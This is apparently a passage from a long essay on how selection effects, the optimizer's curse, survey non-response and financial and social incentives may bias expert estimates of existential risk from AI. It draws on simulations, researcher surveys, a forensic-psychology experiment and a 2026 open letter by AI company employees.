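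An engineer who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will probably go back to engineering. If asked for a reason on the spot, the engineer may give a poor one that specialists can easily answer. The forecasters argued that the engineer might produce a much better objection after working on it for several years. They worried most about losing well-informed people in this way, such as neuroscientists or machine-learning engineers. They also noted that the researchers whom the field regards as its sceptics still think AI is very important, so a debate between them and the rest of the field may leave out most of the range of informed opinion.

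But one of the forecasters had seen defenders of evolution, who were right, build up the same kind of archive against creationism, with a reply to every standard objection. We should expect any group of committed advocates to compile such replies, so having them is little evidence of whether the group is correct. The forecasters thought it more relevant to ask whether people move towards one side as they become better informed. However, Trammell's filter can also make it look as though they do, and ruling that out requires following the same people over time and counting the ones who leave.

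The published debate about AI has some of this imbalance. When the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a sceptical talk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered it point by point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). People convinced of the risk have also collected some of the objections to it. Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, classifies the kinds of doubt about AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and then suggests ways to reduce them. Even in a scrupulous catalogue, an objection can lose force because the compiler has no reason to spend months strengthening it.

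Many critics write for a general audience, and a newspaper column has little room for a long argument. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, note that the criticism has appeared particularly in popular media, where some scholars argue that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems. Some of these critics study AI's harms professionally, but in a neighbouring field. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed that people who worry about present-day AI and doubt that human-level systems are close tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

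### How much effort is enough

A MIRI staff member replied to Sempere that the comparison with apologetics was unfair, because people in this field look for flaws in their own arguments. For example, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument and lists its gaps, and the MIRI staff member had published a list of reasons for worrying less. Sempere answered that MIRI employs people to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to argue that MIRI is wrong. Paying for such work is one possible remedy.

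The MIRI staff member had a better reply, which was that an imbalance of effort matters less as a debate gets older. People have argued about AI risk for many years, and once both sides have found most of their good arguments, even ten times as much effort on one side makes little difference. To see how this could work, consider a simple model in which each side has 20 good arguments to find, and one person working full-time for a year has a 5% chance of finding any particular one.

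| Years of work by advocates | Years of work by sceptics | Arguments advocates find | Arguments sceptics find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In every row, advocates work ten times as much as sceptics, although the two sides are in fact equally strong. An outsider who counted arguments would find advocates ahead by eight to one early in the debate and level with sceptics at the end.

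The model treats all years of work as equal, and the MIRI staff member conceded that they are not. More effort might have gone into finding objections than into finding reasons for concern, but the work on objections was shallower, such as what people do to win an office argument or write an opinion piece. If the best objections take years of continuous work to find, any number of casual critics could miss them. AI also keeps changing, and each new kind of system can give both sides something new to argue about. The imbalance has probably stopped mattering for simple objections to AI risk, which thousands of people have had the chance to raise. It could still be large for technical objections, and for risks that only a few dozen people have studied.

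We also can't measure the imbalance by counting what advocates publish, because someone who sincerely believes that a danger is large will write mostly about reasons to fear it. The MIRI staff member warned that if readers distrust such a person for giving too many arguments for danger, and doubt the person's sincerity for giving as many against, no high estimate can persuade them. Sempere agreed that specialists were sincere, but thought the problem could lie in the community as a whole without any individual hiding anything. Sempere responded by giving much less weight to loose chains of reasoning, while still being moved by experiments, mathematical proofs and very strong arguments. This is a sensible way to treat evidence from a filtered debate. A proof that anyone can check is no weaker when its critics leave, and a missing counterargument can mislead readers most when each step is merely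 plausible.

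## Which risks and which estimates get attention

Someone choosing a career, a foundation dividing a budget or an author drawing up a list of dangers will usually compare several risks and give most attention to whichever looks largest. The estimate for that risk therefore tends to be too high, even if nobody involved is biased.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a researcher separately estimates two risks that both have true odds of 1 to 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Neither estimate is biased on the log-odds scale, because the possible errors cancel out. But in three of the four equally likely combinations of errors, at least one estimate is too high, so the risk ranked first appears to have odds of 1 to 10. The researcher underestimates the top risk only if both estimates are too low. On average, its estimated base-10 log-odds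 are half a unit too high, a factor of about three in the odds.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Anyone who always chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which is zero on average.

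The effect grows with the number of options and with the size of the errors. If all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The table converts these figures into the factors by which the odds are overestimated when all the risks are equally large.

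| Risks compared | Average overestimate of the top risk, in standard deviations | Factor if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude | Factor if it is two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 110 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 320 | 100,000 |

The optimizer's curse is strongest when the risks are equal. It weakens when one risk is much larger than the rest, because the researcher will usually pick that one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation and found that the curse weakens more slowly than they had reported. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. A field that compares many threats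 and sends most of its money and recruits to the top few has therefore probably overestimated those few, even if it has ranked them correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to people who choose a career by picking the worst threat. Suppose five risks are equally large. Many people each estimate all five, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and go to work on the risk they rate highest. With five options, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so the typical specialist in every field overestimates the odds of their own risk by a factor of about 14. They also put the odds of the other four at about half the true value, because a person's five errors average out to zero. A typical specialist therefore rates their own risk as about 28 times as likely as the others.

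This pattern puzzled the LessWrong contributor in 2011. It can arise even if people don't have to reach some threshold of alarm before joining a field, because a person who thinks all five risks are small will still choose to study the one that seems largest. In this example, the errors would cancel if someone asked all the specialists about all five risks, because for each risk a fifth of them would give odds that were far too high and the rest would give odds that were somewhat too low.

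### A simulation with a hundred threats

Estimates of existential risk may contain very large errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first told people the chances of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude.

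In June 2026 titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. For each threat, the program draws a true probability of extinction from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so about one threat in ten exceeds 1 in 1 million and one in 100 exceeds 1 in 100,000. The program then multiplies each probability by a random error, drawn from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The curve's standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so about a third of the estimates are more than 100 times too high or too low. titotal based the standard deviation on the spread of answers within groups of experts.

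Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat's probability at 6.64% when it was really 0.00002%. The median is not far below the factor of 100,000 in the table for 100 equally large risks, because this power law makes the threats nearly equal. Their true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with two for the errors, so a threat's rank depends mostly on the error in its estimate.

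With ten threats, the overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000. By titotal's rule of thumb, reducing the standard deviation of the errors by one order of magnitude reduces the overestimate about a hundredfold, so a standard deviation of one order of magnitude still leaves it in the hundreds. Raising the exponent to 4 brings the true probabilities closer together, but this makes little difference because the errors are already much larger than the differences between them. Lowering it to 1.5 spreads them out and reduces the overestimate noticeably. A researcher who underestimates the average threat by a factor of 1,000 still overestimates the top one by a factor of about ten or more. titotal could reverse the result only by combining several favourable assumptions, including a much wider spread of true risks, only ten threats, smaller errors and a strong bias towards optimism.

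Another version compares 50 speculative threats, whose estimates have errors of two orders of magnitude, with 50 well-grounded ones, whose estimates have errors of one order of magnitude. The true probabilities in both groups follow the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat appeared 175 times as probable as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was actually about four times as probable as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, a smaller gap than error alone produced here. titotal concludes that someone who starts from Ord's numbers but regards the one for AI as much less certain could reasonably decide that nuclear war is the larger threat.

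These results depend heavily on the assumed distribution of true risks, which nobody can check. titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one. But those laws describe the sizes of events within one kind of hazard, while the simulation needs the probabilities of extinction from different kinds, as titotal acknowledges. The chosen law also implies only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. Anyone who starts from that assumption will dismiss almost any estimate of 1% unless it is very precise.

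Other assumptions produce very different answers. If the true probabilities and the errors both followed bell curves with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the estimate for the top threat of 100 would be about 3,500 times too high. If the true probabilities kept that spread, but the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the researcher compared only ten threats, the top estimate would be about five times too high. We can be much more confident of the direction of the effect than of its size.

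Correlated errors also weaken the curse. In the two-risk example, if a gloomy or cheerful outlook always pushes both estimates the same way, the top risk is equally likely to come out ten times too high or ten times too low, and the average bias disappears. Smith and Winkler expected some positive correlation in practice, because estimates for different options often share components. A researcher's figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war might all depend on one judgement about how well governments respond to danger. titotal left correlation out of the simulation and accepts that including it would probably reduce the overestimate. However, a shared error still distorts the total, since a gloomy researcher overestimates every risk at once.

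A different threat usually comes top in each run of the simulation, which suggests that researchers who worked independently should disagree about which danger is largest. But AI, nuclear war and pandemics appear near the top of many real lists. titotal replies that the people making the lists are not independent. Yudkowsky considered a war fought with nanotechnology the top threat in 1999, then settled on AI in the early 2000s and wrote about it in a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ord later worked alongside Bostrom, and the effective altruism movement grew up in close contact with Yudkowsky's followers. One early overestimate could have spread through all these groups. titotal suggests that, with a new threat, a prominent researcher might guess 5%, others might adjust their guesses towards it, and 5% would soon become the moderate position.

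This account explains how groups could agree without reaching their conclusions independently, but they would also agree if the early estimate had been right. titotal finds it harder to tell such a story about nuclear war, and thinks this might be a reason to trust its high ranking more. We can learn more from people outside these circles. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave much lower estimates than specialists did. But their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 1% for extinction from any cause, so they too thought AI made up a large part of the danger. They had exchanged arguments with specialists during the tournament, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent group's would be.

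In titotal's view, the curse can indirectly affect even people who have only ever studied one risk, because they probably heard of that risk, and of the arguments for it, from people who had already ranked it highly.

### Who answers the surveys

A survey's sample depends on whom the organisers invite and who chooses to answer. The 19% median estimate for extinction at the 2008 Oxford conference came from people who had chosen to attend, but they were probably less biased about which risk was largest. One commentator pointed out that most attendees worked on hazards other than AI, such as asteroids and nuclear or biological weapons, yet their median estimate for extinction from AI was as high as for any other risk. Surveying people who study different risks can reduce the bias that comes from their choice of which risk to study, but their estimates of the total risk may still be too high.

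AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not specialise in risk. In 2023, it emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

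Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If people who hold a view are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the odds of finding that view among the respondents are three times too high. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* wrote that, with such a difference, the 2023 survey would find that about 40% of researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance when the true share was 20%. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one.

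A smaller difference in response rates could still change the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. If these respondents were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, fewer than half of all the researchers invited would give a chance that high, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

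AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several efforts to prevent or detect selection bias. The survey's organisers paid respondents $50 and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few could have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so their low response rate would have reduced the overall estimate.

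Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the most useful check, because they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of alarm about AI. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, 53% of the other respondents would have too. Eager participation by specialists therefore cannot explain the 5% median.

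People who refuse to take part because they reject the subject are harder to detect. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Some critics object to the choice of people invited. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, notes that the organisers left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell received an invitation but ignored it, as she generally does with emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. A surplus of junior respondents would probably have little effect on the estimates of extinction risk, because Grace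 and colleagues found that these differed little with seniority. Leaving out the ethics conferences could matter more, and checks for non-response cannot detect the effect because they cover only the people invited.

In small surveys of specialists, a few people can change the result. The survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk found a mean estimate of 40% and a median of 30% for an existential catastrophe from AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them intended. Another survey, of 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations, covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse, so its estimates should have been higher. Instead, the mean was 23% and the median 10%. One difference was that 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the second. The five gave a mean estimate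 of 80%. Without them and the people who named no employer, the first survey's mean fell to 28% and its median to 26%.

MIRI staff's answers account for much of the gap between the two surveys' means but little of the gap between their medians. The format of the questions may also have contributed to the differences. The second survey had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were more normal. The first survey let respondents write in any number, and its organiser worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high.

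### Probabilities and worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger and more recent survey that did not ask for a probability of extinction. In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects, and they analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4%. They give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts calculated its 15% response rate in a way closer to this, so its rate was nearer to two times as high than four. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

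A research team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, or at most 10.4% when combined with the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Combining other related categories would raise their totals similarly, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

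The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. The spread of false information also ranked first when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The surveys differ mainly in what their organisers wanted to know. Grace wants to know whether AI researchers share the concern about extinction, because people have often assumed that none of them do. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions, and they want policymakers to give less attention to speculative risks. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad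 as extinction or that only 3% of them name existential risk as their greatest worry, and the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and says in its *FAQ* that it will publish the results soon. The published answers from both teams date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not reflect how researchers have reacted to the rapid progress since then.

### What researchers are willing to say in public

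Some researchers give lower estimates in public than they hold in private. In an online discussion of the 44-person survey, one researcher recalled giving lower probabilities than usual of transformative AI within ten years to people who might find high ones off-putting. The researcher had not done this deliberately and noticed it only after two conversations. In an earlier survey, the same researcher had felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions that respected colleagues would probably answer with 10%, despite believing that the survey was anonymous.

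If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the record does not clearly support this. The 44-person survey produced high estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys produced noticeably lower ones. The groups and questions differed, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Asking the same people for both a public and an anonymous estimate would be more informative.

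Researchers in established disciplines may have more to lose by discussing extreme events. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many at first disputed that this could happen. Manheim explained that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the experts imagine what properties such a disease would need. Only one continued to call it impossible, arguing that public health services would always be able to stop it. The experts still refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

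Manheim's questions may have drawn out beliefs that the experts had been reluctant to express, or they may have pushed the experts towards higher estimates. In either case, a reader who collects only published statements will miss these experts' views. If people in one field can discuss extinction freely and people in another cannot, the first field's risk will look larger in published estimates, even if the two fields' private estimates are the same.

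### Which estimates people repeat

Researchers and journalists also choose which published estimates to repeat. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and concluded that people who study existential risk often cite poorly founded estimates when better ones exist. For example, they often cite one estimate of supervolcano eruption frequency that is higher than most and that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

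Beard and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A single figure from a famous scientist is easy to report and carries that person's authority, and people often seem readier to accept it than a collective judgement. Authors also have little incentive to show how weak an estimate is, since readers may find them less credible if they state their uncertainty, and setting out their reasoning may expose a mistake.

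Papers sometimes get little attention for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls co-writing a paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", that overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's and appeared a year later. His paper has received three citations in about 20 years. He wonders whether its dry title was part of the problem, though he also thinks Smith and Winkler's paper was better.

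A preference for striking numbers would favour weak estimates even if nobody meant to exaggerate, for the same reason that speculative threats ranked highest in titotal's simulation. Suppose ten researchers estimate the same risk without bias. Five use careful methods, with errors of half an order of magnitude, and five make rough guesses, with errors of one and a half orders of magnitude. A journalist who quotes the highest estimate will pick a rough guess nearly nine times out of ten, and so will a sceptic who quotes the lowest.

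## Pay, status and identity as pressures on an estimate

Even if everyone in a field gave a high estimate before joining it, they could still weigh new evidence fairly. Motivated reasoning is a separate influence that can affect them after they join. A person whose salary, friendships or sense of purpose depends on a danger has reasons to keep believing in it. Those reasons can change which evidence they look for, how much weight they give it, or only what they say aloud.

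Suppose 20 independent pieces of evidence bear on a risk. Ten each double the odds and ten each halve them, so someone who weighs all 20 correctly ends up with the odds she started with. A specialist who looks harder for signs of danger might find nine of the worrying pieces and only five of the reassuring ones. Her odds will be 16 times too high, even if she weighs each of those pieces correctly.

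Another specialist finds all 20 pieces but gives the reassuring ones slightly too little weight. Each reassuring piece should subtract 0.30 from the log-odds, but if given only 80% of its proper weight, it subtracts 0.24, and the shortfalls add up. The table shows the factor by which they inflate the odds when the evidence is evenly balanced.

| Pieces of evidence | Reassuring pieces count for 90% | Reassuring pieces count for 80% |
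|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 |
| 100 | 32 | 1,000 |

A slight bias in how a specialist weighs each piece of evidence can grow over years of study, although pieces of evidence overlap and colleagues catch some mistakes. If a specialist weighs the evidence fairly but always multiplies the odds by ten in public, the error stays at a factor of ten however long they study.

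### Money, standing and purpose

If money biases researchers' estimates, the estimates should favour the interests of whoever pays the researchers, and shift when the payer changes. Researchers with secure posts or private incomes should be less affected. The direction of the bias depends on the job. In the dispute over modified influenza viruses, a scientist who conducted the research had a financial reason to find it safe, while a scientist with a grant to prevent pandemics could have a reason to find it dangerous.

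Wanting colleagues' respect pulls people towards what those colleagues believe. This should narrow the range of opinion within each group but leave the differences between groups in place. It can also lower estimates, as with the researcher who felt uneasy about giving a much higher answer than respected colleagues would.

People also want their work to matter. A programmer who already has money and respect may still like the idea of helping to save the world, and would lose that if the danger turned out to be negligible. Certain doom would also make the work pointless, so this motive should favour the belief that a risk is large and that the right people can reduce it. The motive should persist after retirement, because people still want to have spent their careers well. Yampolskiy, at 99%, is an exception, although a person can also find purpose in warning others.

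We can't test these predictions well by comparing specialists with different employers, because they chose those employers. A proper test would assign people to a side at random.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Experts in American courts tend to assess sexual offenders in ways that suit the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish two explanations. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, or experts may come to favour the side that pays them. Their team had run an experiment to test whether experts come to favour the paying side even when lawyers haven't chosen them for their views.

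For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers gave 118 experts free training in two standard risk-assessment tools, and all but ten returned about three weeks later for a day's work at $400. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at more work to come. All the experts then scored the same files from real past cases.

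With one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, experts rate traits such as superficial charm to produce a score out of 40. On the three main files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

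The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert will score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

The bias was far from universal. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), an account by a forensic psychologist, reports that on the Static-99R, a more structured tool, the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases. The two sides' scores also overlapped widely. In one case, scores on the psychopathy checklist ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defence's. The researchers found no trait that predicted which experts would shift. The experts thought the problem affected other people. Public employees suspected private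 practitioners, and experienced assessors suspected beginners.

To see roughly how much a shift like this could change estimates of existential risk, suppose again that informed opinion has a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds. A gap of 0.85 standard deviations would then be a factor of about seven in the odds. But this gap is between two opposing sides, and the experiment had no neutral group. If both sides moved equally, each would be wrong by a factor of slightly less than three. A weak link between belief and entry could cause a larger, tenfold shift, and the two shifts combined would make the odds about 27 times too high.

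Risk specialists could face stronger pressure than the forensic experts did in the experiment. They may spend decades with the same colleagues, and they choose their own evidence, while the forensic experts had identical files. They also have no scoring manual, and the forensic experts were more biased on the tool that left more to judgement. But most specialists don't have a client who wants a particular answer. The experiment also didn't separate payment and loyalty from information, because the lawyer told the prosecution's experts that offenders who came to trial were more likely than others to reoffend, and they might have taken this as a reason to give higher scores. It is also unclear from the scores whether the experts believed them or were only trying to please the lawyer.

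Later experiments have produced mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that they were working for the defence, the prosecution or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against it more. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not remove this difference. If risk specialists behave the same way, motive could affect the arguments in their reports more than the probabilities they give. Otzipka and Volbert also cite earlier work by McAuliff and Arter, who found the bias particularly when evidence was ambiguous, as most evidence about existential risk is.

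Forensic psychologists also select their own cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 who practised in places with the death penalty. About 9% would assess defendants in capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution. Their average support for the death penalty was 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among the 68% who would work for either side or the court. An expert hired by the defence may therefore already favour that side and then come to favour it more, and the same could happen to someone who joins an institute that studies extinction.

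### Who pays for research on existential risk

In a small field, many researchers may depend on the same few donors. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the field gets a disproportionate share of its support from billionaires and millionaires. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up Open Philanthropy with their fortune. By December 2021, it had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk. Elon Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin had supported its $25 million programme on AI safety.

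Cremer and Kemp worry mainly that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over what researchers study and recommend. Donors often hold advisory positions as well, and the field's founding ideas closely resemble those popular in Silicon Valley. Cremer and Kemp note that researchers attribute most of the risk to new technologies but rarely ask how to stop dangerous ones. On this account, donors' views may influence the choice of remedies more than the size of the estimates. Cremer and Kemp give no example of a donor asking for a higher estimate. Both worked at institutes with links to these donors, so they had something to lose by making the criticism.

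Shared funding also makes it less useful to average many estimates. Suppose ten organisations estimate a risk, each with an error whose standard deviation is one unit of log-odds. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.32. If a common funder's outlook gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation rises to 0.74, and adding 90 more organisations with the same funder only reduces it to 0.71.

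The 2021 figures are five years old and leave out what AI companies spend on their own research. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ senior people to work on the dangers of AI. These companies profit from the technology, so money may push their specialists' estimates in the opposite direction from a worried donor's grant. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (September 2026) wrote that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A safety researcher with shares in the company would lose money if investors decided its products were too dangerous to sell.

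### The pay cut and the job

Many specialists find it absurd to suggest that they exaggerate for money. People with the skills to study AI or engineered viruses could usually earn more by building products, so few would choose this research to get rich. Sceptics reply that this argument covers only the decision to enter the field. After ten years of publishing on one danger, a specialist has a job, a reputation and a circle of colleagues that all depend on other people taking that danger seriously.

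Taking a pay cut to study catastrophic risk is good evidence that a researcher was sincere at the time, but it also suggests that they were unusually convinced of the risk. Citing the pay cut to rebut a charge of greed therefore strengthens the case for selection bias. The pay cut may also give the researcher a motive to keep believing the risk is high, since it is painful to conclude that one gave up a larger salary for nothing.

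The sceptics' answer is strongest for people whose skills are useful only in the field. A machine-learning engineer who stops believing in AI risk can probably find another well-paid job within months, but a philosopher who specialises in extinction may not. If job security affects estimates, the philosopher's should fall less in response to good news than the engineer's. Status is harder for both to replace, since a reputation among AI safety researchers wouldn't carry over to an ordinary software company.

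The argument from incentives is also too easy to make, because it applies equally to specialists in climate change, nuclear war or any other danger, whether or not the danger is real. With the incentives reversed, it applies to people who deny the danger.

### Developers who gain from reassurance

Yampolskiy argues that AI developers have reasons to think AI is safe, because their careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on being able to develop it without obstruction. He compares them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes did not cause cancer, and to oil companies, which rejected concerns about climate change despite knowing better. In one case, senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on funding for AI research.

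Developers' self-respect may also affect their estimates. Yampolskiy cites the suggestion that people who value their own intelligence may resist the idea that a machine could surpass them. Given these motives, we would expect low estimates from people who build AI or invest in it, just as we would expect high ones from specialists given theirs, but we can't infer from either group's motives whose estimates are right.

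Some critics think AI companies also gain from warnings, because describing a product as frightening makes it sound powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Others suspect that companies want rules that would keep out competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance raised this possibility in a speech in Paris in February 2025.

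If a company gains from reassuring cautious customers and from raising alarm when it lobbies for rules, we can't predict from its interests what it will say. It is more useful to ask what a person stands to lose by making a particular statement. A statement against the speaker's own interest is better evidence of sincerity, because fewer people would make it without believing it.

### The July letter

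In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

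Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 1 if it slows down alone. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer an agreement to slow down over both racing.

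A company in this position can support a joint slowdown because it fears AI or because it wants relief from an expensive race. Its support also requires little of the company until an agreement exists. The letter is therefore only modest evidence of how dangerous the signatories think AI is, although it counts against the simple prediction that people who profit from AI will always play down the risk.

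Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Anthropic may attract people who are already worried, or its employees may have felt more pressure to sign because their colleagues had. They also knew their chief executive agreed with them. We can't treat the other 96% of employees as opponents, since some may never have seen the letter.

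Signing would have been more clearly against the signatories' interests if they had asked their own employers to slow down whether or not competitors did, or offered to give up pay that depended on faster progress. A signature is also stronger evidence when the signer's managers oppose the letter. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing. Trent mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent presents this as part of Anthropic's usual pattern of publicity. But a theory that treats both a company's lobbying and an employee's resignation as marketing could explain almost any warning, so it is little help in judging one.

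### The charge of regulatory capture

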